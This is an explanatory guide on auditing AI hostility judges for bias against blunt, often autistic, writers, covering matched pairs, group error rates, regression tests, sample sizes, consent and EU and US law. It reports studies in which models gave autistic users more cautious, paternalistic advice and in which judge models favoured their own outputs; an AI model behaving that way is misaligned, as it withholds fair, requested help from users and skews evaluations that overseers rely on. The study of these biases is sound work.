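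People who did not write the pairs need to check them. Gaebler and colleagues changed names and pronouns to signal race and gender, then confirmed that the models usually detected these signals more than 90 per cent of the time. An evaluation team can do the equivalent by asking readers whether the two versions in each pair say the same thing and which is blunter, then dropping the pairs that fail.

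A language model can write pairs with little effort. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes using Gemini 2.0 Flash to alter one superficial feature of an answer while preserving everything else as far as possible. But a model told to write "like an autistic person" may produce a caricature. In the rewriting experiment by Rizvi and colleagues, the model Dolphin Mistral received a sentence about finding an autistic person annoying. Its neurotypical version described a bland social encounter, and its autistic version sounded like a complaint from an autism forum. Neither was really a rewrite, yet this model's output scored as faithful on the automatic similarity measures.

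A safer method is to start with directly worded messages that autistic people have sent and given permission to use, and have someone soften them. The direct version in each pair is then genuine, but the softened version might sound artificial, so the team should also make some pairs by starting with a tactful message and making it more direct.

Even perfect pairs test only the features the team thought to vary. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model could ignore an applicant's name and still react to other signs of race or gender in the application. The models they tested could often infer both even after the researchers removed the obvious clues. Similarly, a hostility model might pass every test of greetings and capitals and still rate autistic writers as more hostile because of some other feature of their writing.

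### Authentic messages

Alternatively, the team can collect messages that autistic and non-autistic people wrote in everyday life and compare how often the model wrongly flags messages from each group. This comparison covers every feature of their writing, including those nobody has thought of. However, the two groups may have written about different things, so a difference in error rates could come from the subject matter instead of the way they write.

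Wang and Song show how misleading this can be. Across the whole test suite, their models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than others. Most of that gap disappeared when they compared identical templates. The extra flags came largely from slurs that group members have reclaimed, which the suite included only for certain groups. A comparison of employees could mislead in the same way if the autistic volunteers were more likely than the others to work in, say, a complaints department.

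As a compromise, the team could ask all the volunteers to reply to the same ten emails, which controls the topic and leaves the style to the writer. But Livingston and colleagues warned that people may write more carefully when they know someone is studying their emails. Asking for old messages avoids that problem, but email threads usually contain words from people who haven't agreed to take part.

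The two designs measure different things, and a team with the money should use both. If the pairs show a penalty but the authentic messages show no gap, autistic employees may rarely use the feature that was varied, or something else in their writing may offset the penalty. If the authentic messages show a gap but the pairs don't, the cause is probably the topic or a feature that the pairs didn't vary.

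### Error rates for each group

The most important measure for this company is the false positive rate by group, or $P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless, group})$. The vertical bar means "given", so this is the chance that the judge flags a harmless message from a writer in that group. The team also needs the rate of missed hostility, $P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{hostile, group})$.

These invented results show why one figure isn't enough:

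| | Autistic writers | Non-autistic writers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 45 of 900 (5%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Hostile messages missed | 9 of 100 (9%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| All messages judged correctly | 946 of 1,000 | 946 of 1,000 |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but autistic writers of harmless messages are two and a half times as likely as non-autistic ones to be referred to a manager. The model also misses a third of the attacks by non-autistic writers. A model that reacted to bluntness and missed politely worded insults could produce this pattern.

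The team will have difficulty finding enough hostile messages, because few volunteers share the worst things they have written. It could ask people to write some, or make matched pairs from known abusive messages by writing a blunt version and a polite version of each attack.

Calibration is a separate check. A model is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the messages it scores at 0.8 are hostile. The team can sort each group's messages into bands by score, then compare the share that is hostile in each band across groups. This requires authentic messages. In a set of matched pairs, the team decides how many messages are hostile, so the proportion doesn't show how common hostility is in the workplace.

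A model usually can't perform equally well for both groups on all these measures. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages in both groups, but 5 per cent of the first group's messages are attacks and only 2 per cent of the second's. About 81 per cent of its flags will be right for the first group and 62 per cent for the second, because the second group sends fewer attacks. The team has to decide which inequality matters more. If a flag alone can get an innocent person into trouble, equalising the false positive rate seems the better choice.

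### Comparing equally hostile messages

To calculate error rates, the team has to sort every message into "harmless" or "hostile". A method from educational testing avoids this by comparing messages with similar hostility ratings. It looks for differential item functioning, which an exam question shows if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Scheuneman introduced the idea in 1979, and test designers still use it to find questions to examine or remove.

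In the audit, each message takes the place of a person sitting the exam, hostility takes the place of ability, and a flag takes the place of a correct answer. The test fits this equation to the data:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{flag})=a+b\,(\text{rated hostility})+c\,(\text{group})$$

$P(\text{flag})$ is the probability that the model flags a message. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln[P/(1-P)]$. Using it lets the right-hand side take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. "Rated hostility" is the readers' average rating, here on a scale from 0 to 4. "Group" is 1 for an autistic writer and 0 for a non-autistic one.

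The software estimates the values of the other three symbols. The baseline, $a$, is the logit for a non-autistic writer's message that readers rated 0 for hostility. The slope, $b$, is how much the logit rises with each extra point of hostility, and it should be clearly positive. The last, $c$, is the difference in logit between autistic and non-autistic writers whose messages have the same rating, and it should be near zero.

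Suppose the team finds that $a=-5$, $b=1.5$ and $c=0.5$. For a message rated 2, the logit is −2 if the writer is not autistic and −1.5 if the writer is autistic. The model would flag 12 per cent of such messages by non-autistic writers and 18 per cent of equally hostile messages by autistic writers. The odds ratio is $e^c$, or about 1.65.

A penalty might apply only to mild messages and disappear for obvious abuse. To check, the team can add a fourth term, $d\,(\text{rated hostility}\times\text{group})$, and see whether $d$ differs from zero. If the judge flags so few messages that the estimates become unstable, ridge regression helps by pulling extreme coefficients towards zero. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, uses it for this reason.

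This method's weakness is that it assumes the hostility ratings are correct. If the panel overrates the hostility of blunt messages as much as the model does, $c$ will be near zero and the model will look fair. Exam designers have the same problem because they usually measure a student's ability by the score on the exam that contains the suspect question. If the whole exam is unfair, each question can look fine. The team should therefore fit the equation once with the autistic panel's ratings and once with the non-autistic panel's.

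Noisy ratings can have the opposite effect and make a judge look skewed when it isn't. If one group's messages really are more hostile and the ratings only partly capture this, $c$ will include some of that difference. Having more raters per message will reduce the problem.

A judge may also be harsh on everybody, which is a fault but not a skew. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) separated general severity from skew. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered ten questions about the hatefulness of online comments, and the paper compared their answers with those of people who had answered the same questions. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. After allowing for each model's general severity, the group a comment targeted still made a significant difference in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. The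 same analysis would work with the writer's neurotype in place of the targeted group.

The company can judge whether $c$ is large enough to worry about by the usual convention in testing, which treats an odds ratio below about 1.53 as negligible and one above about 1.89 as large (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026, *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*). These correspond to values of $c$ around 0.43 and 0.64. Chambers and Kelley estimated a similar coefficient for autism-forum posts, though they adjusted for features of the text rather than for a human rating. Their estimate was 0.22, an odds ratio of 1.25, which an exam designer would probably have ignored.

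That convention suits exams because one slightly unfair question hardly changes a student's total. A hostility model applies the same skew to every message somebody sends, so it needs a stricter limit. With enough messages, even a trivial $c$ will be statistically significant, so significance isn't a good substitute for that limit. The team should report the estimate with its confidence interval and work out how many people the skew would affect.

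### How many texts are enough?

When flags are rare, an audit needs a lot of text. The number of texts per group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' true flag rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, meaning that if the rates were equal, the audit would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the audit would detect a real difference of this size four times in five.

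Chambers and Kelley found rates of 1.9 and 1.5 per cent for the old AI-text detector. With these rates, the expression in square brackets is about 0.0334 and the squared difference is 0.000016, so $n$ is about 16,400 texts per group. With only 500 texts per group and a rate of 1.5 per cent for non-autistic writers, a team would reliably detect a skew only if the rate for autistic writers were about three times as high. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small audit is therefore very weak evidence that the judge is not skewed.

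The formula assumes that every text is independent. If each writer supplies $m$ texts, the team should multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)r$, where $r$ is the correlation between flags on texts by the same writer. With ten texts per writer and a correlation of 0.1, the team would need 1.9 times as many texts, or about 31,000 per group.

Wrong group labels increase the number of texts needed even more. If a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other, the observed gap shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size. To detect it, the team would then need about 45,500 texts per group, nearly three times as many.

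Matched pairs need far fewer messages, because each message serves as its own comparison. Suppose the model flags 8 per cent of blunt versions and 5 per cent of tactful ones, and flags both versions in 4 per cent of pairs. Detecting that difference would take about 1,060 separate messages in each style, but only about 430 pairs. The team can also learn more from the same data by analysing the scores as well as the flags, since a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is informative even though neither score reaches the 0.8 needed for a flag.

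Pairs can be related to one another too. If 50 pairs come from one writer's emails, a quirk in that person's style could drive the result. Wang and Song resampled whole templates when they calculated their margins of error, and Gaebler and colleagues grouped the synthetic applications that came from the same real one. The team should likewise resample whole writers or group pairs by writer.

### Small rates over many messages

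A false positive rate per message can sound harmless until somebody works out what it means for a person. If the rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance that a harmless writer gets at least one flag in $k$ messages is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the company's model wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of non-autistic employees' messages and 0.3 per cent of autistic employees' messages. After 50 messages each, about 9.5 per cent of the non-autistic employees and 14 per cent of the autistic ones will have been wrongly flagged at least once. The odds ratio per message is 1.50, which an exam designer would still call negligible. Detecting this gap would take about 39,000 harmless messages per group.

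Errors probably aren't independent, because a model that misjudges somebody's style will do so repeatedly. In an extreme case, all the errors among autistic employees would fall on one in 20 of them. The average rate would still be 0.3 per cent, but the rate for those few would be 6 per cent. In 50 messages, only about 5 per cent of autistic employees would be flagged, about three times each. Three reports about the same person look to a manager like a pattern of behaviour, but they are the same error repeated. The team should therefore report how flags are spread across people as well as the average rate.

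### Order, wording and authorship

The design of an audit can produce or hide a skew without anyone noticing. In the GPT-4o study by Haroon and colleagues, for instance, the direct speaker always spoke second, and GPT-4o judged dialogues it had written.

If the model compares two messages, the team should show it each pair in both orders. Soumik found that order barely affected five models, by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same position. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that judge images as well as text, found that some were still quite sensitive to order. If the model judges dialogues, the direct speaker should start half of them.

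The wording of the prompt needs similar treatment. Gaebler and colleagues made four new versions of their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator", for example. The differences they had found between groups persisted. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, and four of the nine models became significantly less likely to give higher ratings for hatefulness. The company's team should test the exact prompt it plans to use and a few rewordings. If the penalty for bluntness appears under only one wording, a later edit to the prompt could introduce or remove it.

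The judge being tested should not write the test messages. Judges can favour their own output, as *MM-JudgeBias* also found. They can also favour models that behave like them, according to research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), so switching to another model from the same company may not be enough. In an audit of bluntness, a judge might instead be harder on its own messages, as GPT-4o may have been. People should write at least some of the messages.

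### A human baseline

The team also needs people to rate the same messages, using the same question and scale, so it can compare their ratings with the model's.

Suppose the model rates the blunt versions 0.6 points more hostile than the tactful ones on a five-point scale. If the non-autistic panel reports a gap of 0.5 points and the autistic panel a gap of 0.1, the model has probably learned a non-autistic reaction to bluntness. If both panels also report a gap of 0.6, the team should reread the pairs, because the blunt versions might contain something unkind that the tactful ones lack. If neither panel reports a gap, the model is penalizing bluntness that neither group rated as more hostile.

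Even if a human panel shows the same gap between neurodivergent and other writers, the model is still misjudging the neurodivergent writers if they meant no harm. It will repeat the panel's mistake with every employee, whereas human managers vary in their judgments.

### Recording neurotype

A good reason to start with matched pairs is that nobody has to reveal a diagnosis. To compare authentic messages, the team needs to know which writers are autistic, so it has to ask them or guess.

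Guessing which writers are autistic has raised ethical problems before. In February 2024, Aditi Jaiswal and Peter Washington published a model that tried to identify autistic people from their tweets. They collected 6.5 million tweets, using the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic to find autistic users, and the model classified 73 per cent of tweets correctly. Five months later they revised the paper. In Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024), *Addendum*, they explain that they deleted the data and the models because they had not obtained explicit consent. They warn that insurers, universities, employers or governments could use such a model to profile people, and recommend that researchers pause this kind of work. They kept the paper in print as a case study of what public data makes possible.

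Guessing which employees are autistic from their writing would also make the audit unreliable. If a classifier were right 73 per cent of the time for both autistic and non-autistic people, and 3 per cent of employees were autistic, only about 8 per cent of the messages it labelled as written by autistic people would be correctly labelled. Worse, it would select people whose writing has the features it uses to classify text as autistic. The audit would then measure how the judge treats people who write that way, and would miss autistic employees who write like everyone else.

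Asking people for their emails is better, but the request needs care. In *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish a community's agreement that a system should exist from a person's agreement to the use of their data. They argue that approval from an ethics board doesn't guarantee either, and that autistic people should lead such projects or help design them from the start. The company would therefore need to ask autistic employees whether they want the audit, and what they would count as a harmful error, before asking anyone for emails.

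An employee asked about their neurotype may reasonably worry that a manager will see the answer. An outside group could hold the data, store neurotype separately from names, and delete the link between them after the analysis. Volunteers should be able to describe themselves without producing a diagnosis, decline to answer, or withdraw later. Publishing the messages could also identify volunteers, even without names, because people can search for distinctive phrases. Chambers and Kelley withheld their collection of Reddit posts to prevent misuse, although this makes their result harder for others to check.

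Withholding neurotype from a model that reacts to style would probably do little to reduce its skew. In the hiring audit by Gaebler and colleagues, removing names and pronouns from the applications made little difference to the gaps between groups. Some companies may prefer not to collect neurotype so that the model can't use it to discriminate, but then they couldn't find out whether the model was skewed.

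A small firm with eight autistic volunteers can't estimate a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, and publishing results for a group that small could reveal who they are. It would do better to test the model with matched pairs and pool its authentic messages with those of other firms, through an outside organisation that never gives any employer its own employees' results.

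## What reduces the skew, and at what cost?

If the audit finds that the company's model rates blunt messages as more hostile than tactful ones with the same content, the company could give the model extra context or instructions, retrain it on different labels, ask it narrower questions, or have people check its flags. Changing the prompt is the cheapest and most tested option. But nobody seems to have tested any remedy on real messages whose autistic writers had explained what they meant, so the evidence is indirect.

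### Telling the model about autism

In the study by Haroon and colleagues, two sentences about autism and neurodiversity made GPT-4o accept almost all the literal replies but helped least with the blunt ones. Mentioning autism can also change a model's behaviour in ways the writer may not want.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured this with requests for advice. They took 12 stereotypes about autistic people from earlier research and wrote a dilemma to test each one. In the dilemma about introversion, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline. Language models then wrote variations, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype. Six models answered every scenario ten times with a user statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without one. In other runs, the user claimed to have the stereotyped trait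 or its opposite, and the answers confirmed that most scenarios tested the intended trait. The models gave about 345,000 answers in total.

When the user disclosed autism, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent without disclosure. Across the six models, disclosure made that advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most models also became more likely to tell users to stay at home instead of going on a date, stick with familiar things, and avoid confronting a stranger who had bumped into them.

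Wohn and colleagues measured each change as a share of the larger rate:

$$\frac{|P_{\text{autism}}-P_{\text{no mention}}|}{\max(P_{\text{autism}},\,P_{\text{no mention}})}$$

This measure gives 0.79 for Claude on the invitations. It can make small changes look large, since a rise from 1 to 2 per cent scores 0.5, the same as a rise from 40 to 80 per cent. But the raw percentages for the invitations clearly show that the change was big.

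Two of the dilemmas were closer to bluntness. In these, the user wonders whether to tell a friend that her boyfriend is unpleasant, or whether to point out a small mistake in a colleague's presentation. Disclosing autism barely changed the advice in either (a score of 0.06 at most). The presentation dilemma was a poor test, though, because most of the models didn't react consistently even when users described themselves as mean.

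The researchers also interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about the cautious advice. One was "outright pissed off" that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out, while another thought the same advice made some sense. A third was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". One complained that the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". Most said they would still disclose their autism when asking a chatbot for advice about other people, and only one said they would not. Several preferred to describe a specific trait or need rather than give a diagnosis.

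The results suggest a risk for automated judges, though the models tested are now old, had to choose between two options, and were giving advice rather than grading writing. A hiring model told that an applicant is autistic might excuse a blunt answer but rate the applicant as less able to deal with clients. The interviewees' preference for specifics suggests a safer prompt, such as "This writer often leaves out greetings and answers questions literally". That would give the judge the relevant fact without the stereotypes attached to a diagnosis, but it also needs testing.

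### Telling the model what to do

Direct instructions may reduce the skew more than a description of the person does. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* tested a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 24 requests, some of which asked for help with masking. For example, one user's boss keeps telling them to "read the room", and they ask how to force themselves to act more normal.

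The models answered each request with no context, with an invented profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus four instructions. One instruction was not to advise the user to mask or "seem normal". Two LLM judges then scored each of the 576 responses from 0 to 4 for how strongly it encouraged masking.

| Model | No context | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
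| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference, while the instructions cut the scores by 44 and 36 per cent. The exact reductions are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 0.29 and 0.40 for the last column. Models would be expected to encourage masking less when instructed not to, so the more useful result is that they did not infer this from the profile.

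No people rated the responses, so the study can't show that neurodivergent users would prefer them. The two judges agreed well on masking and on how well a response acknowledged the user's experience, but they agreed no better than chance on infantilising, stereotyping, pathologising and refusing. Most scores for those four faults were close to zero, which makes agreement hard to measure, so the study provides little evidence of how common they are.

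The drawback of the instruction is that it can override what the user asked for. With it, both models told the user with the critical boss that the goal wasn't to act normal, and offered to help work out what the boss meant. Many people would welcome that, but someone who has already decided to mask for one important meeting may just want the tips they asked for.

For the company's hostility model, "Do not treat a missing greeting as a sign of hostility" is probably a better addition than "The writer may be autistic", because it covers every blunt writer and doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The team would still have to rerun its matched pairs, because when Lukassen and colleagues told judges to ignore length, the instruction did not fully work.

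### Giving some annotators more weight

A company that trains its own classifier could change the labels instead. In *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026) propose giving more weight to some annotators' labels than others' when looking for prejudice against autistic people. They tested this on the AUTALIC sentences, using the nine volunteers who had labelled them.

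Each volunteer took a questionnaire on autistic traits, a questionnaire on acceptance of autistic people, and a reaction-time test of implicit bias. The researchers rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the bias score so that a higher number meant less bias. They then calculated

$$R_i=\frac{\hat{x}_{\text{traits},i}+\hat{x}_{\text{acceptance},i}+\hat{x}_{\text{low bias},i}}{3},\qquad W_i=\frac{R_i}{\bar{R}},\qquad \hat{y}=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,y_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

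Here $R_i$ is annotator $i$'s "trust score", $\bar{R}$ is the average trust score in that annotator's team, and $W_i$ is the annotator's weight. The annotator's label, $y_i$, is 1 for ableist and 0 for not ableist. A sentence counts as ableist if the weighted average $\hat{y}$ is above 0.5.

The weights ranged from 0.881 to 1.168, which is too narrow to change the outcome when all three annotators cast yes-or-no votes. The average weight in a team is always 1, so the weights in a team of three add up to 3. If the annotator with a weight of 1.168 calls a sentence ableist and the other two disagree, $\hat{y}$ is 1.168/3, or 0.39, and the majority still wins. The weights can matter only in other cases, such as when one vote is missing and the remaining two conflict.

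The effect was accordingly small. Rizvi and colleagues compared the labels with the verdicts of eight language models, each tested with seven prompts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Switching from majority labels to weighted ones lowered the models' agreement by 0.012 on average. Agreement fell in 84 per cent of the 56 model-prompt combinations, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that majority voting systematically under-represents autistic and autism-accepting perspectives, but a shift of 0.012 is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

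A more serious objection is that the formula is circular. It defines a trustworthy annotator partly as one who accepts autistic people, so it gives more weight to labels from accepting people, whether or not those labels are more accurate. Lower agreement with the models doesn't show that the weighted labels are better. Showing that would require independent evidence of which sentences were prejudiced.

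A reasonable reply is that a majority vote also presupposes an answer, and that prejudice against autistic people probably makes someone worse at recognising that prejudice. The annotator with the most bias gave 99.3 per cent of the sentences a non-neutral label, compared with 28 to 44 per cent for the others. But the researchers could have identified this annotator from the labels alone, without testing anyone's attitudes.

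The case for such weights is weaker still for judging hostility, because autistic traits don't obviously help people recognise a threat. Even on prejudice, the three volunteers who scored in the autistic range agreed with each other only modestly (kappa 0.21), and weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference. Using their labels as examples in the prompt did not help the models. Average agreement was 0.155 without examples, 0.103 with examples from those three, and 0.099 with examples from non-autistic volunteers.

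Weighting also requires annotators to hand over sensitive test results. When Rizvi and colleagues first published AUTALIC, they kept the volunteers' individual identities private.

Other researchers doubt that weighting should be based on a person's group. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) cites evidence that an annotator's past judgements predict how they will label new texts much better than demographic details do. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) criticises treating an annotator's social position as fixed, and favours having annotators explain how it shapes each judgement. An autistic annotator might write, "I read this as a request for the version number, because I would ask that way." Such notes would take longer to collect, but they would help a team tell a different interpretation from a careless mistake.

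The company might do better to skip the weights, train the classifier to predict the autistic and non-autistic panels' ratings separately, and have a person read any message where the two predictions differ widely.

### Asking narrower questions

A judge that gives one score for hostility can mix together threats, insults and a missing greeting. Scoring each separately makes the mixing visible. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, warn against a similar confusion between hate and offence in research on abusive language.

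Before the change, the company might tell the model to "Rate the hostility of this message from 0 to 1". Afterwards, it could ask the model four questions. The table shows the answers the company would want for two messages.

| Question | "Sections one to four are done. You did not say which version you need." | "So lovely that your daughter likes her new school! It would be a shame if you spoke to the auditors." |
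|---|---|---|
| Does the message threaten anyone? (yes, no or unclear) | No | Yes |
| Does it insult or demean anyone? (yes, no or unclear) | No | No |
| What facts does it state? | Four sections are finished; the version is unspecified | The recipient's daughter likes her new school |
| How warm is the wording, from 0 to 4? | 0 | 3 |

Only the answers about threats and insults would decide whether a person sees the message. The company should still record the warmth score, so that the team can check whether colder messages keep getting more "yes" answers than equally harmless warm ones. If they do, tone is still affecting the judge's answers about threats and insults. Putting each question in a separate request might reduce this, but the judge would cost more to run.

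Nobody seems to have tested this rubric on blunt writing. Gao and colleagues found that detailed criteria can make a judge stricter, so a longer prompt isn't necessarily fairer.

Letting a model answer "unclear" is useful because two lines of text often don't reveal a motive. The chatbots that Yuan and colleagues tested rarely treated an ambiguous situation as unresolved, so a model used as a judge may need to be told explicitly that it can. If it answers "unclear" for 2 per cent of 20,000 messages a week, and each takes three minutes to read, reviewers will need 20 hours a week. The skew can also persist in which messages get reviewed. If most of the unclear ones come from autistic employees, reviewers will read far more of their private correspondence than anybody else's.

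### Human review and appeal

Human review helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes from the model. Suppose a company's model flags 60 blunt but harmless employee messages as hostile. If the reviewers agree with 10 per cent of the flags, six messages will still count as hostile. If the reviewers share the model's bias against bluntness and agree with 70 per cent, 42 messages will, and the company will be more confident in the result because a person confirmed it.

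A model's explanation can make reviewers more likely to accept its verdict. Some of the autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed saw charts of the models' cautious advice and assumed the reasoning was condescending, but judged the advice more favourably after reading the explanations. Similarly, a fluent explanation of why a message is "dismissive" could persuade a reviewer even if the reasons it gave had not affected the score. Reviewers should therefore read the message and the conversation around it, and write down their own verdict, before they see the model's.

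The company should also tell the employee which message the model flagged, why, and what could happen next. The employee could then reply, "I needed the version number to finish the report", which is good evidence of intent and reveals no diagnosis. Any appeal should be heard by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision, which did not happen in Orion Newby's case at Adelphi University.

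Appeals put the work on the person who was misjudged, and some people won't complain about their employer. When an appeal succeeds, the company should recheck similar flagged messages from people who never appealed, because those flags may also be wrong. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged messages, because appeals won't reveal abuse that the model missed.

### Fitting the remedy to the job

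Appeals are a weak protection in hiring, because a rejected applicant may never learn that tone was the reason. It is safer to assess whether an answer gives evidence of the skill in question, and not to score tone unless the job requires it. A job calming angry customers does, but a practice conversation with an upset customer would test that skill better than the warmth of a cover letter. Without tone scores, the employer loses a quick way to filter applications and has to read more of them.

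On a public forum, moderators can restore a post after an appeal, so one mistake does less damage. Forums also have different needs. A bereavement group may reasonably ask for gentleness, while a forum for reporting software faults has little reason to. Moderators who want gentleness can post that rule for every member to see, which is fairer to literal readers than having a model enforce an unwritten rule.

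A curt message to a chatbot, such as "Wrong again. Stop apologising and fix line 12", hurts nobody, so a chatbot company checking users' messages can ignore rudeness and look only for threats to people and attempts at misuse. That removes most of the opportunity to penalise users for how they write. If the company adds human review before banning anyone, its staff will have to read private conversations.

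Skew is hardest to police when a judge model scores a chatbot's answers during training, because there is no human writer to appeal an unfair score. If the judge scores softened answers even slightly higher, training can teach the chatbot to avoid plain speech with everybody. Developers can check for this by having the judge compare plain and softened versions of the same correct answer, and by counting words like "perhaps" in the chatbot's output as training goes on. They can also reward accuracy and completeness separately, and reward warmth only where the user's request calls for it.

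Rewarding the plainest answer every time would also be a mistake. One of Wohn and colleagues' interviewees wanted advice to be "more direct, straightforward", but another said that "little comfort words aren't horrible". Current models can already adjust how much they soften their answers. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* reports that softening words fell from about two per response to fewer than 0.5 when the prompt described a neurodivergent user. Developers could preserve that flexibility by including requests for both styles in the training data.

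### Abuse that a lenient judge would miss

The main danger is that a model trained not to flag bluntness will also miss blunt abuse. Suppose 100 of 2,000 blunt messages are attacks. At a threshold of 0.8, the model catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless messages, which is 57. At 0.9, it catches 60 and wrongly flags 1 per cent, or 19. The higher threshold therefore wrongly flags 38 fewer harmless messages but misses 20 more attacks. Choosing between them is a value judgement that depends on what happens after a message is flagged and how bad the attacks are.

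Neurodivergent people could be harmed by a correction as well as by the skew, because they also receive hostile messages. If a company's filter has learned to read harsh sentences as directness, it might let through a colleague's message telling an autistic employee "Nobody wants you on this project." Wohn and colleagues found that models were already more likely to advise autistic users against confronting someone who had wronged them. If the employee asked such a model what to do about the colleague, it might advise letting it go.

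Applying a lower standard only to autistic writers would make this worse. It would require the company to know who is autistic, and it would give abusive people a reason to claim a diagnosis. It would also imply that autistic people can't be held responsible for cruelty, which many would find insulting. The company can avoid all three problems by treating missing pleasantries as harmless and threats as serious, whoever the writer is.

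A better judge can also reduce both kinds of error at once, unlike a higher threshold. The small models that Rizvi and colleagues tested had much room to improve on both. On average, only 17 per cent of the sentences they flagged were ableist, and they missed 47 per cent of the ableist ones. They also relied heavily on keywords, flagging words like "aspie" in 68 per cent of the cases where the annotators with autistic traits saw no problem. A model that relied less on them could make fewer false accusations and catch more prejudice.

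The narrower questions about threats and insults are meant to bring the same kind of improvement, which is why the table includes the second message. The team should test any remedy on polite and blunt attacks as well as harmless messages. If the false positive rate falls only because the model flags less of everything, the remedy has the same effect as raising the threshold.

### What the law requires

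Disability law already applies to employers that use such software. The EU's 2000 Employment Equality Directive prohibits apparently neutral practices that put disabled people at a particular disadvantage at work, unless the employer can justify them. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from using selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Both laws require reasonable accommodation, such as a different form of interview.

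Neither law mentions language models, but a style penalty could fall under either. An applicant would still have to show that the software caused a disadvantage, which is difficult without seeing the scores. The American law generally prohibits employers from asking about disability before they make a job offer, so an employer that wants to audit its hiring software needs legal advice before it asks applicants about their neurotype.

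The EU has made such audits easier. Health data normally gets special legal protection, and the EU's AI Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process it to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

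The same amendment delayed the AI Act's main duties. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, which lists employment and education among these uses. For moderation, a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post. All but the smallest platforms must also offer an appeal that software does not decide alone.

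The AI Act also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety uses. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that systems that infer emotions from written text alone fall outside the ban, so it would not cover a model that scores only the text of employees' emails for anger. The law firm Freshfields points out that keystroke patterns count as biometric data, so a tool that judged an employee's mood partly from their typing rhythm could be illegal.

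These limits come from guidelines that the European Commission describes as non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that software the ban doesn't cover may still break other laws, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
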